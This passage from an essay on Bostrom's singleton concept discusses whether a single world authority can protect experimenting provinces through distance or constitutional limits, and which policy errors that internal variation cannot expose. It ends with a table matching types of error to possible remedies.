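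Great distance could protect experiments without relying on anyone's promise. The nearest star beyond the Sun is about 4.2 light years away, so a government on Earth would hear about a new policy there 4.2 years late, and its order to stop would take another 4.2 years to arrive. The experiment would therefore run for more than eight years even if the government objected. But the colonists could use the same delay to build weapons. A cautious singleton might send machines to enforce its rules and prevent this, and distance would then give the experiments very little protection.

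### When protection creates a rival

If the centre can cancel any of these protections at will, they depend on its self-restraint. If it can't, it no longer has final authority over the matters they cover, and whether it is still a singleton depends on what those matters are.

Bostrom's definition leaves some room for protected provinces, since a singleton must control things like taxes and territory but doesn't need to be able to close a school. It could therefore lack the power to overrule its provinces on education, medicine or family law. But the provinces need some way to resist if the centre breaks its word. If they can force the centre to back down by withholding taxes, the centre's control over taxation is incomplete, and they could use the same threat in a dispute over weapons.

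Alternatively, Bostrom's broad idea of an agency would allow the singleton to be the whole constitutional order, including the provinces and courts, instead of just the central government. A world federation might then be a singleton with strong internal protections if every part could restrain the others but all would unite against a rebel. Its provinces could experiment with almost anything except the rules and beliefs that held the federation together.

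### Errors that provinces can't reveal

The singleton would probably keep its security system the same everywhere, including weapons inspections, armed forces and the surveillance that supports them. A province that opted out might become the kind of threat the system was meant to prevent. But any hidden flaw in the system, such as accepting a forged order, would then exist in every province. Teams of official attackers, like AlphaStar's exploiters, could find some weaknesses. They couldn't show whether people would be better off under a different system, because nobody would be living under one.

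The rule for stopping trials creates a similar blind spot. If the centre ends every trial that is doing badly after five years, it will miss any policy that only starts to work in the seventh. It could let some provinces use a ten-year rule, but it would then need a standard for comparing the two rules. It could also vary that standard, but someone would still have to choose which standards to try and when to stop. In a singleton, these choices end with one final procedure and no alternative to compare it with. Separate states are not designed to share a final procedure, though they may come to share one by imitating each other.

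| Where the error lies | Can internal variation reveal it? | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| One province's policy | Yes, if other provinces do something different and the harm shows up in time | Comparable records and published failures |
| A method used in some provinces | Yes, if others use a different method on the same problem | Assigning methods deliberately and repeating important trials |
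| A harm that is slow or rare | Only if the trial lasts long enough or meets the right crisis | Long fixed terms and varied local conditions |
| An assumption behind every trial | No, because every result depends on it | Designers with different theories and some trials chosen by lottery |
| The standard of success | No, because every trial is judged by it | Evaluators with different values whom the centre can't replace |
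| The rule for stopping trials | No, because the missing results never appear | Continuing a random sample of trials that the rule would end |
| The shared security system | No, because no province may operate without it | Simulated attacks, which find only some of the flaws |
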